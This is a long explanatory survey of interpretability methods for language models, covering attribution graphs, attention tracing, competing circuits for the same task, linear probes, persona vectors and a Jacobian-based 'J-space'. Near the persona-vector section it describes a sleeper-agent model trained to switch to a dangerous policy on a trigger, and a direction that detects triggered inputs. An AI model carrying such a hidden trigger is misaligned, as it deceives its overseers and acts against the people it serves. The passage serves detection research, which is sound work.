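In the most convincing test, the researchers traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must have been able to look up the capital of whatever state its features represented. When the researchers swapped in places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer.

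The experiment shows that the two-step route exists and affects the output, but not how much of the original answer came from that route rather than the shortcut.

A graph like this could sometimes help a reader judge an answer. Suppose a model placed Dallas in Oklahoma and answered "Oklahoma City". The graph might show "Oklahoma" as an intermediate step, and a reader who knew where Dallas is would see the mistake. But if the model had the right state and recalled the wrong capital, the graph would show "Texas" leading to, say, "Houston". The reader would then learn little more about whether the answer was correct than they could from the answer alone.

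The graph for 36 + 59 is less intuitive. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to be real, but the graph is not precise enough to predict every result.

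### How often the method works

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They based this estimate on their own judgement of their graphs and said it was difficult to quantify precisely. They also stressed that the published cases were successes, and that even in these cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

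The 50% match rate is how often the 18-layer model's replacement model gives the same next token, while the "quarter" figure is how often expert researchers learned something from a graph of Haiku. People with less training would probably learn something less often, since even the researchers describe their interface as fairly complex and say it takes time to master.

Interventions test the graphs more objectively. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs capture something real. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. The effects one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further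 layers. A graph that is right about a single step may therefore still be wrong about the result of a long chain of steps.

### Why the model attended where it did

A serious limitation of freezing attention is that the graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. For example, when a prompt describes visits to an Aunt Sally and later breaks off just after a second "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that attention carried it forward. Earlier work on attention heads could explain why the model attended to "Sally", and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a regression here.

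Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, and 1945 is option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer back to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, which someone checking the answer would want to see.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover attention. A head's match score for two positions depends on the current position's vector x and the earlier position's vector y. If features v and u, with activations a and b, make up most of these vectors, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

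$$\text{score} = x^{\top} W_{QK}\, y \approx \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j\right)$$

The matrix W combines the head's query and key steps. (The full version includes bias and error terms.) A large term in the sum means that one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position together raised the head's attention.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge in the graph, but the number of possible chains through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this growth by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. As a result, they lost the linear treatment of the MLP layers that transcoders had made possible.

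On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match against, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, perhaps because other heads compensated. Freezing the attention of the remaining heads cut the number they had to change by more than half.

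On the question about the war, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on option B, 1945. Weakening those features on B and adding them to A or C changed the model's choice. Error terms partly obscured where the "correct answer" features came from.

They also asked Haiku the yes-or-no question of whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads responded when the fruit and the colour matched, and another responded when they didn't. Substituting a "red" feature for a "yellow" one in the input to these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. They found no clear evidence for the process they had expected, in which the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

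Tracing these heads comes closer to what a user needs than tracing how the model retrieves a fact, because it shows the model assessing a statement, though that assessment may be wrong.

The method explains attention scores, but a position's score alone doesn't determine how much attention it gets, because positions compete for attention. A head may attend to one word mainly because something suppressed its score for another, and researchers still have to search for such effects by hand. In other work on attention, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that helps researchers investigate what individual heads do.

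### Missing and inactive features

Error terms can make up most of a graph when the text is unusual. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for malicious software after the request was written in scrambled letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Missing features also make negative results hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half of the poems they examined, Haiku activated features for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have lacked features for the planned words.

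Training a larger CLT reduces the reconstruction error but makes the features more specific, so readers have to combine more of them to form an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they found covered only some of the prompts, and larger CLTs had narrower features. Larger CLTs also showed signs of being slightly less faithful when the researchers intervened on them.

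The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when it receives a question. Features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To understand why the model made something up, a researcher may therefore need to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but a standard graph leaves them out.

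The researchers worked around this by comparing a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". The comparison worked because they already suspected that familiarity mattered. Of the method's gaps, this one may matter most for trust, since users would want a warning when a model answers confidently about something unfamiliar.

### Automating the labels and groups

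Human labels are slow to produce and sometimes wrong. Even in addition, where every input is easy to list, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features when they relied on ordinary text examples. For example, they labelled a feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5". They expect such mistakes to be much more common with vaguer concepts.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process. Their system calculates which words in the prompt drove each unit in the graph and which possible outputs the unit pushed up or down. It groups units with similar profiles, and language models then write descriptions of each group. Another language model predicts the group's profile from each description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

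The automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs on eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas prompt, while an expert's descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.65. However, the automatic figures use the best of 20 attempts, picked by the same score, and the expert had no such advantage. A language model also did the predicting, so the scores don't show that people would find the automatic descriptions clearer.

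ADAG also traced Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on prompts like the Dallas one, and sorted the model's units into 64 groups. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other groups had little effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues also found groups that changed how often the model gave harmful medical advice. But the graph includes only active units, so ADAG doesn't solve the problem of inactive features.

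ADAG works with ordinary MLP neurons, which raises the question of whether transcoders are needed. Arora and colleagues cite their earlier finding that neuron circuits can be about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. But Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features substantially outperformed neurons on their measures. The two groups used different models and different ways of selecting neurons, so their results don't settle the question. Neurons are part of the original model, so no second network can misrepresent them. However, each neuron may do several unrelated jobs, and grouping neurons by what they do on a set of prompts only partly deals with this.

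### Reading features from the weights

An attribution graph describes the model's computation on one prompt, but the weights that connect features are the same for every prompt, so they might show what a feature does in general. Interference makes these weights hard to interpret, because two features may have a large weight between them even though they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect in practice.

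*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents two tools for this kind of analysis. WeightLens finds tokens and earlier features whose connection to a feature is unusually strong, then runs the candidate tokens through the model and keeps those that activate the feature. It doesn't need a large collection of texts or a language model to write the description. It produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most features in the two newer models depend on context, so a list of tokens can't describe them.

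CircuitLens is meant for those features. It traces which earlier words contributed to a feature through the attention heads and which later words the feature helped to produce. Tracing one feature in Gemma showed that it mainly helped to generate phrases such as "the basis of". The words that activated it, such as "on", suggest only a role to do with prepositions. CircuitLens also groups the texts that activate a feature by the circuit behind each activation. At one layer, features averaged 4.5 such groups, so a single short label would often have been misleading.

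Both tools gave clearer descriptions than some existing methods, but every method did badly on the study's faithfulness test, which measures whether changing a feature moves the model's output in the way its description implies. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among features and suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits, which seems sensible. Until someone does so, a clear description of a single feature is weak evidence of how that feature affects the model's output.

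### Open tools and sparser models

Anthropic did not release the software it uses to train CLTs, which made its results hard for others to check. Draye and colleagues published an open library for training, automatic labelling and graph building. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Compression cut the storage needed for the activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

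The reported scores on GPT-2 and the Llama model are about 0.95 for completeness and about 0.8 for replacement. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error term. These scores are high, but both models are far smaller than the ones most people use, and the library still freezes attention.

Yang and colleagues extended circuit tracing to Gemma-3-4B, a model that processes images as well as text. They relied on human experts to assemble the circuits. They ran their interventions after replacing the model's MLP layers with transcoders, so the experiments confirm how the replacement model behaves but provide less evidence about the original.

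Another approach is to train the language model to be easier to trace. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training among the methods that build interpretability into a model. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every entry in the residual stream. Weight-sparse training forces the weights on most of these connections to zero, so each neuron has few inputs and outputs, and the circuit for a simple task can be small enough to follow by hand. Researchers can study the model's parts directly, without a transcoder or the errors it introduces.

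The restriction also limits what a model of a given size can compute, and a neuron with few connections may still be hard to describe. The method does not explain models already in use. A developer could train a sparse model to give the same answers as an existing one, but would have to show that both models reach those answers in the same way.

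## Is there one right circuit for a behaviour?

A behaviour may not have a single right circuit, although researchers often speak of "the" circuit for it. A model may use different circuits for different prompts of the same kind, and several circuits may account for the same answers equally well. Both problems remain even when an explanation covers more of the model.

### Different prompts, different circuits

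Wang and colleagues found their circuit for the Mary and John task (IOI) by averaging over many prompts. Barez and colleagues call such a circuit task-level, as opposed to a query-level circuit, which explains the answer to one prompt.

Averaging or adding up a connection's scores can hide differences between token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a connection that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another. The sum is zero, so the connection looks irrelevant although it matters at both tokens. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, adding up scores across positions changed 17% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, while using a different sample of prompts changed only about 4%.

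Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts from the match score that determines how much a head attends to an earlier position. It splits the score into contributions from pairs of directions:

$$\text{score} = x^{\top} W_{QK}\, y = \sum_k \sigma_k \left(x^{\top} u_k\right)\left(v_k^{\top} y\right)$$

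As before, x and y are the vectors at the current and earlier positions. The head compares how far x points along u with how far y points along v, and σ is the weight it gives to that pair of directions. Anything an earlier component wrote along one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their influence on the head's attention, then removes them in order until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads that sent them. It needs only one run of the model and no replacement model, but it doesn't trace what led an MLP layer to send a signal.

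In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names. L9H9, one of the name movers, appeared in both groups but received different signals. In a prompt that began "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden" and then had Jack give away a basketball, four earlier heads marked Kelly as the second item in a pair, and L9H9 responded to that mark. In a prompt about Justin and Daniel, the answer was Justin, who came first, so this mark could not identify him. L9H9 relied instead on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure.

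The explanation "L9H9 copied the name" is therefore correct for both prompts but omits how the model chose the name. The pattern doesn't hold in every model. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped mainly by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and many are unreliable. A description passed a fairly lenient test if a judge model matched it to the signal's strongest examples more often than to random text. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the descriptions passed, but in the larger Gemma-2 2B only 31% did. The grouping of circuits is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these descriptions.

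### A circuit for one exam question

IOI prompts are simple and artificial. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits that explain answers to individual questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 connections between its attention heads, MLP layers, input and output.

To measure how well a circuit matches the model, they first define a margin, L, which is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three. They then compare the full model, M, with the circuit, C, on the question q. They also run the model on a corrupted question, q′, which lacks the key information. The measure is called Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF):

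$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

A score of 1 means the circuit has the same margin as the model. A score of 0 means the circuit's margin differs from the model's by at least as much as corrupting the question would change the model's margin.

On one marketing question, the model's margin was −0.04, meaning it gave the correct option less probability than the average wrong one. The margin was −0.16 for the corrupted question and 0.10 for one circuit. An older measure divides the circuit's improvement over the corrupted run by the model's improvement. It scored this circuit at 2.15, where 1 is supposed to be perfect. NDF scores it at 0, which is better because a circuit that favours the correct option can't explain why the model didn't.

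With 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total, the circuits reached an average NDF of 0.6, which Wu and Barez describe as recovering about 60% of the model's performance on a question. A circuit with this score can still choose a different answer from the model, so the score is not the percentage of questions on which they agree. For example, if the model's margin is 0.10, the corrupted margin is −0.20 and the circuit's margin is −0.02, the NDF is 0.6, but the circuit does not favour the correct option.

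To find such small circuits, they wrote nine paraphrases of each question, built one circuit from the original and one from each paraphrase, and kept the circuit with the highest NDF on the original question. With the original question alone, they needed 200,000 connections, about 52% of the total, to reach the same score. A large circuit may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a computation spread across the model.

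Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score that is then reported could reward luck. But on one IOI prompt, circuits limited to 500 connections each shared 66 connections, far more than chance would produce. The high-scoring circuits were also more useful in a test on gender bias in GPT-2 Small. Removing gender-related features found in the best circuit reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst. So the search results aren't just luck, even though most of the connections differ from one circuit to the next.

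### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a model can reach "Paris" by two routes, A and B, and either is enough.

| Routes left working | Answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | Paris |
| A only | Paris |
| B only | Paris |
| Neither | Something else |

Suppose one researcher isolates route A through a model, sees that it gives the right answer, and reports it as the circuit, while another does the same with route B. Both circuits match the model on every prompt the researchers tried, so we can't tell which one describes the model by comparing inputs and outputs. More prompts might reveal a difference, but two procedures can agree on every possible input and still work differently. For example, we can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time or by calculating n(n + 1)/2.

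*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as checking for "at least one but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

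Researchers found 85 circuits in a single network that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values between inputs and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers could map them onto the neurons in 159 ways, so even this strict causal test did not identify a single explanation.

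These are tiny networks trained on logic tasks. The number of valid explanations fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, so there may be fewer for a language model, which learns a vast number of tasks. But larger networks had far more valid explanations than smaller ones.

### Twenty circuits for Mary and John

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2. Their search learns a probability, p, of keeping each connection. The circuit must do the task alone, with every other connection set to zero, and the model must fail without the circuit. After finding one circuit, R, they search again with a penalty for reusing its connections:

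$$\text{loss} = \text{errors} + a \cdot \text{size} + b \cdot \text{leftover} + c \cdot \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

The first three terms penalise a circuit for getting the task wrong, for being large and for leaving some of the ability outside it. The last term is the sum of the probabilities of keeping the connections from R, divided by the total number of connections, |E|. The values a, b and c set how much each term counts.

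Two circuits found for IOI have 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the right name every time, but they share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those used by either. Across the nine tasks tested, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by between 4.1% and 11%. Twenty runs of the IOI search produced circuits that used 7,382 different connections in total, and only 11 of those appeared in every circuit.

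This is strong evidence that a search can return very different circuits that pass the same tests, but some of the paper's broader conclusions seem too strong. Chen and colleagues say that the overlap between the two IOI circuits is close to chance. However, the circuits share 96 connections, roughly double the 46 or so that two random selections of the same sizes would share, even though the search was designed to avoid overlap. All 20 circuits have 11 connections in common, while 20 random selections would almost certainly have none. Those 11 connections alone do the task with over 90% accuracy, so they look like a common core.

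They answer that even the core is not essential. They reduced it to three connections, which still produced the right name 86.7% of the time. When they banned all three, the search found no good circuit for the full task, but it found good ones for each name order separately. However, these circuits may be solving an easier problem, because when the order is fixed, a circuit can answer correctly by copying the name in a fixed place, without checking which name is repeated.

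The three-connection circuit may itself rely on a shortcut. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to L10H7 and the output. Wang and colleagues classed L10H7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In this circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, which is enough to favour "Mary". This is a guess, but if it's right, the circuit solves the task in a way that the intact model probably doesn't.

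The two larger circuits also don't behave like routes A and B. Removing the first from the model leaves 93% of the second's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. If the second were an independent route, the model should still have been able to do the task. The experiments show that either circuit can do the task when everything else is disabled, but not that the model normally uses both.

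Part of the problem is that "chooses the right name" is an easy test to pass. Suppose ten connections each add 1 to Mary's lead over John, and a lead of 5 is enough to pass. Any five connections then form a passing circuit, which gives 252 different circuits of that size, even though all ten connections contribute equally. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument mathematically. When they used a different search method and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits rose from 6% to 34%, so a stricter test narrows the choice but still doesn't leave one circuit.

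### How researchers can respond

One response is to intervene on the full model. In the two-route example, removing either A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. The correct account is "A or B", which neither researcher reported. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their three connections. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. This is odd because the three connections form a chain, so removing one should do as much harm as removing two. Finding such cases means removing connections together, and researchers can't test every combination because GPT-2 Small has more than 500 million pairs of connections.

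Researchers can also report a set of circuits and how much they vary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting the overlap between the resulting circuits. They found that a component's causal effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt, even when they calculate it exactly, and that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits.

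It is reasonable to want stable results, but how to interpret a change in the circuit depends on what else changed. If the same search on the same prompt gives a different circuit each time, we can't rely on any single result. If the circuit changes when the names in the prompt swap places, as Franco and colleagues found, the model may be processing the two prompts differently. A stable result can also be wrong, since a search program that always tries the same route first will always report that route.

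Another option is to accept several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They also discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. I think accepting several explanations works well when they are at different levels, such as one that names attention heads and one that names the features they carry. But each explanation still has to be true, and in the two-route example, "the model needs A" and "the model needs B" are both false.

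### Five ways to test an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate every explanation on five dimensions, because a method can do well on one and badly on another, as when it produces an explanation that names only route A.

| Dimension | What it asks | Result for "route A" |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | No, if A gets a high score, because removing A changes nothing |
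| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the cited parts account for? | Depends on the measure: A alone gives every answer, but removing it affects none |
| Stability | Does the result survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Perhaps not, since another search may return B |
| Causal validity | Are the cited parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Sufficient but not necessary |
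| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Easy to understand, but readers will wrongly expect the model to fail without A |

Specificity is the share of an intervention's total effect that falls on the behaviour being explained rather than on a set of control behaviours. Measuring it helps avoid citing a part that almost every behaviour depends on. For necessity and sufficiency, the proposed protocol also compares the cited parts with random parts of the same size. Mahale's six heads failed this comparison on necessity.

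Barez and colleagues acknowledge that testing all five dimensions of the framework takes a lot of resources, that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary, and that studies with people are slow. The measures of human interpretability are also limited. They cover prediction, whether people can repair the model's errors, and whether people agree on what an explanation means, but not discrimination.

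### What one circuit leaves the user not knowing

Wu and Barez illustrate their method with a medical question about a man with sarcoidosis whose legs hurt more when they bear weight. The model chooses option A, avascular necrosis, which is the death of bone tissue. Suppose it reached this answer by two routes, one that connects the symptoms with bone damage and one that favours whichever option comes first. A doctor who sees only the first route will probably find the answer well supported, but would have good reason to distrust it if the search had returned the second route instead.

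A diagram of one circuit doesn't show the doctor how many circuits the program tested before selecting this one, or whether the model would give the same answer with this circuit removed. The doctor also can't tell from the diagram whether rewording the question or reordering the options would have produced a different circuit or a different diagnosis.

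## Can behaviour be explained without tracing a circuit?

Researchers can say useful things about a model's behaviour without working out which circuit produced it. Some study what the activations as a whole represent, such as a personality trait or a step in a calculation, and from this a user can learn something about what the model is disposed to do. Others look at the texts the model was trained on, which may show where an answer came from. Neither approach requires choosing between rival circuits, but redundancy is again a problem for both.

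### Linear probes

We can treat a model's activations at one position as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model stores a property in a simple way, activations that have the property will lie further along some direction in that space than activations that don't. A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for such a direction. Researchers label many activations, h, and train the probe to predict the labels:

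$$\hat{y} = g\left(W h + b\right)$$

Training determines W, which holds the directions, and b, which shifts the scores. The function g turns the scores into a prediction. If the probe predicts the property well on new text, the property can be read from the activations.

However, the probe may have learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn those labels by memorising them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

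| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more complex probe was 0.1 points more accurate, but it could memorise almost anything, so its score says much less about ELMo.

Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. A probe therefore does best on the control task by simply memorising labels, while on the real task it also benefits from using context. Selectivity can still warn that a probe can memorise too much, but it doesn't precisely measure what the model represents.

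The most useful probe for a user would predict whether an answer is correct. Researchers can train one on questions with known answers, but it may do worse on other kinds of question. It will also fail wherever the activations don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Subtracting one average from another

Researchers can also find a direction without training a classifier. They average the activations for responses that show a trait and subtract the average for responses that show its opposite. When the trait is part of a chatbot's personality, they call the result a persona vector.

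In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used this method to show people how a chatbot would probably behave, based on its system prompt (the instructions its creator writes before any conversation). For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts and 40 situations. For empathy, one prompt asked for compassion and its opposite asked for detachment, and one situation was a friend losing their job.

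A small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responded to every situation under every prompt, which gave 400 responses. Another language model rated how strongly each response showed the trait, and Karny and colleagues discarded those that didn't show what the prompt had asked for. They averaged the remaining activations in each group and subtracted:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}} \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

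The score is the projection of a new activation onto the persona vector, meaning how far the activation lies along it. Karny and colleagues projected the activation at the last token of the system prompt, so they could score a chatbot before it generated any text.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the trait was flattery.

| Activations | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two flattering responses | (4, 7) and (6, 5) | (5, 6) |
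| Two blunt responses | (1, 3) and (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

Subtracting the mean blunt activation, (2, 2), from the mean flattering activation, (5, 6), gives the persona vector (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Projecting a new activation of (4, 3) onto this vector gives (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 4.8. The flattering responses average 7.8 and the blunt ones 2.8, so the new activation is 40% of the way from blunt to flattering.

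An activation of (8, 0) also scores 4.8, although it is far from (4, 3), because a projection ignores everything that doesn't lie along the chosen direction. The direction also includes every average difference between the two groups, even unintended ones. If the flattering responses were longer, for example, the direction would partly measure length.

A detector can work well even if its direction doesn't mean what its name suggests. Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then switch to a dangerous policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues built their direction from pairs of yes and no answers to a question asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous. The direction separated triggered from normal inputs with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that the activations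 for the two kinds of input were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The result shows that the direction can detect triggered inputs, but it doesn't show that the model represented its own behaviour as dangerous.

### Is the information used?

A probe or a projection shows that information is present in the activations. Later parts of the model may ignore it, so researchers also intervene. In steering, they add a multiple of the vector while the model runs:

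$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), negative steering could counteract unwanted traits acquired during further training. In the flattery example, an α of 0.5 moves (4, 3) to (5.5, 5) and raises its score from 4.8 to 7.3. If the model then flatters more, later parts of the model must respond to something along that direction.

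Steering shows what a direction can do when researchers push on it, but not how much it contributed to the original answer. To find that out, they can remove the information instead. In amnesic probing, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

This turns (4, 3) into (1.12, −0.84), which scores zero. But even blunt responses average 2.8, so the model may rarely produce activations that score zero. If its behaviour changes, we can't be sure whether that behaviour depended on information about flattery or the unusual activation disrupted the model.

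If an intervention changes nothing, redundancy may be the reason, as it was with attention heads. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small's activations for the Mary and John task and found features that responded strongly to particular names. Ablating one lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 for the name it responded to. Yet with fifteen such features ablated at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56). This is a small study by a single independent researcher, but it is a clear example of why a feature's strong response to an input shouldn't count as evidence that it strongly influences the output.

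### The J-space

Probes and persona vectors only find what researchers decide to look for. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs neither a list of traits nor labelled examples, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

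They used Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in one list would change if we slightly changed each number in another. Here the lists are the residual stream at layer ℓ and the residual stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\text{average}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right]$$

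They averaged over 1,000 prompts because a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is using the concept for in that text. Applying the average and then the model's own final steps gives a probability for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

W_U is the model's final matrix, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax converts the logits to probabilities. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, outputs a ranked list of words. Each word has its own direction in the activations. The J-space consists of everything that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, typically up to 25.

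When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

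The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than other ways of representing the same concept. For 90 two-step questions, they found a direction for the unspoken concept by subtracting averages, without using the lens, and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space, swapping it changed the answer in only 6% of trials. Part of a representation can therefore account for most of its variance but have little direct effect on the answer, which a probe alone would not reveal.

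The J-space does not control everything the model does. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in it while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and chose Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, because it used a different copy of the language information for routine writing.

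A larger ablation had a similar result. Removing the strongest J-space directions over a wide range of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. The doctor's sarcoidosis question was also multiple-choice, so the lens might show very little of why the model picked option A.

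### What a list of words leaves out

The J-space typically contains about 25 active directions at a time and accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the model, and they don't know whether earlier layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it.

The lens also shows only concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) appears as two separate words. A list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related. If "Texas" and "Oklahoma" both appeared for a question about Dallas, the reader couldn't tell which state the model had assigned to the city. The researchers can't make sense of some lists.

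*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), also published by Anthropic, contains reviews by outside experts. One reviewer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, tried the method with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced several results, including a weak effect of swaps on what the model reported. Their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks this may be because they made mistakes or because the model was less capable.

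On the two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This makes the intermediate swaps harder to interpret, because the directions for "France" and "Paris" may overlap. Swapping "France" could then change the answer by altering "Paris" directly, even if the model never used France as a step. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this in Claude and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works in two steps. The evidence for readable intermediate steps is therefore good for Claude but mixed for Qwen.

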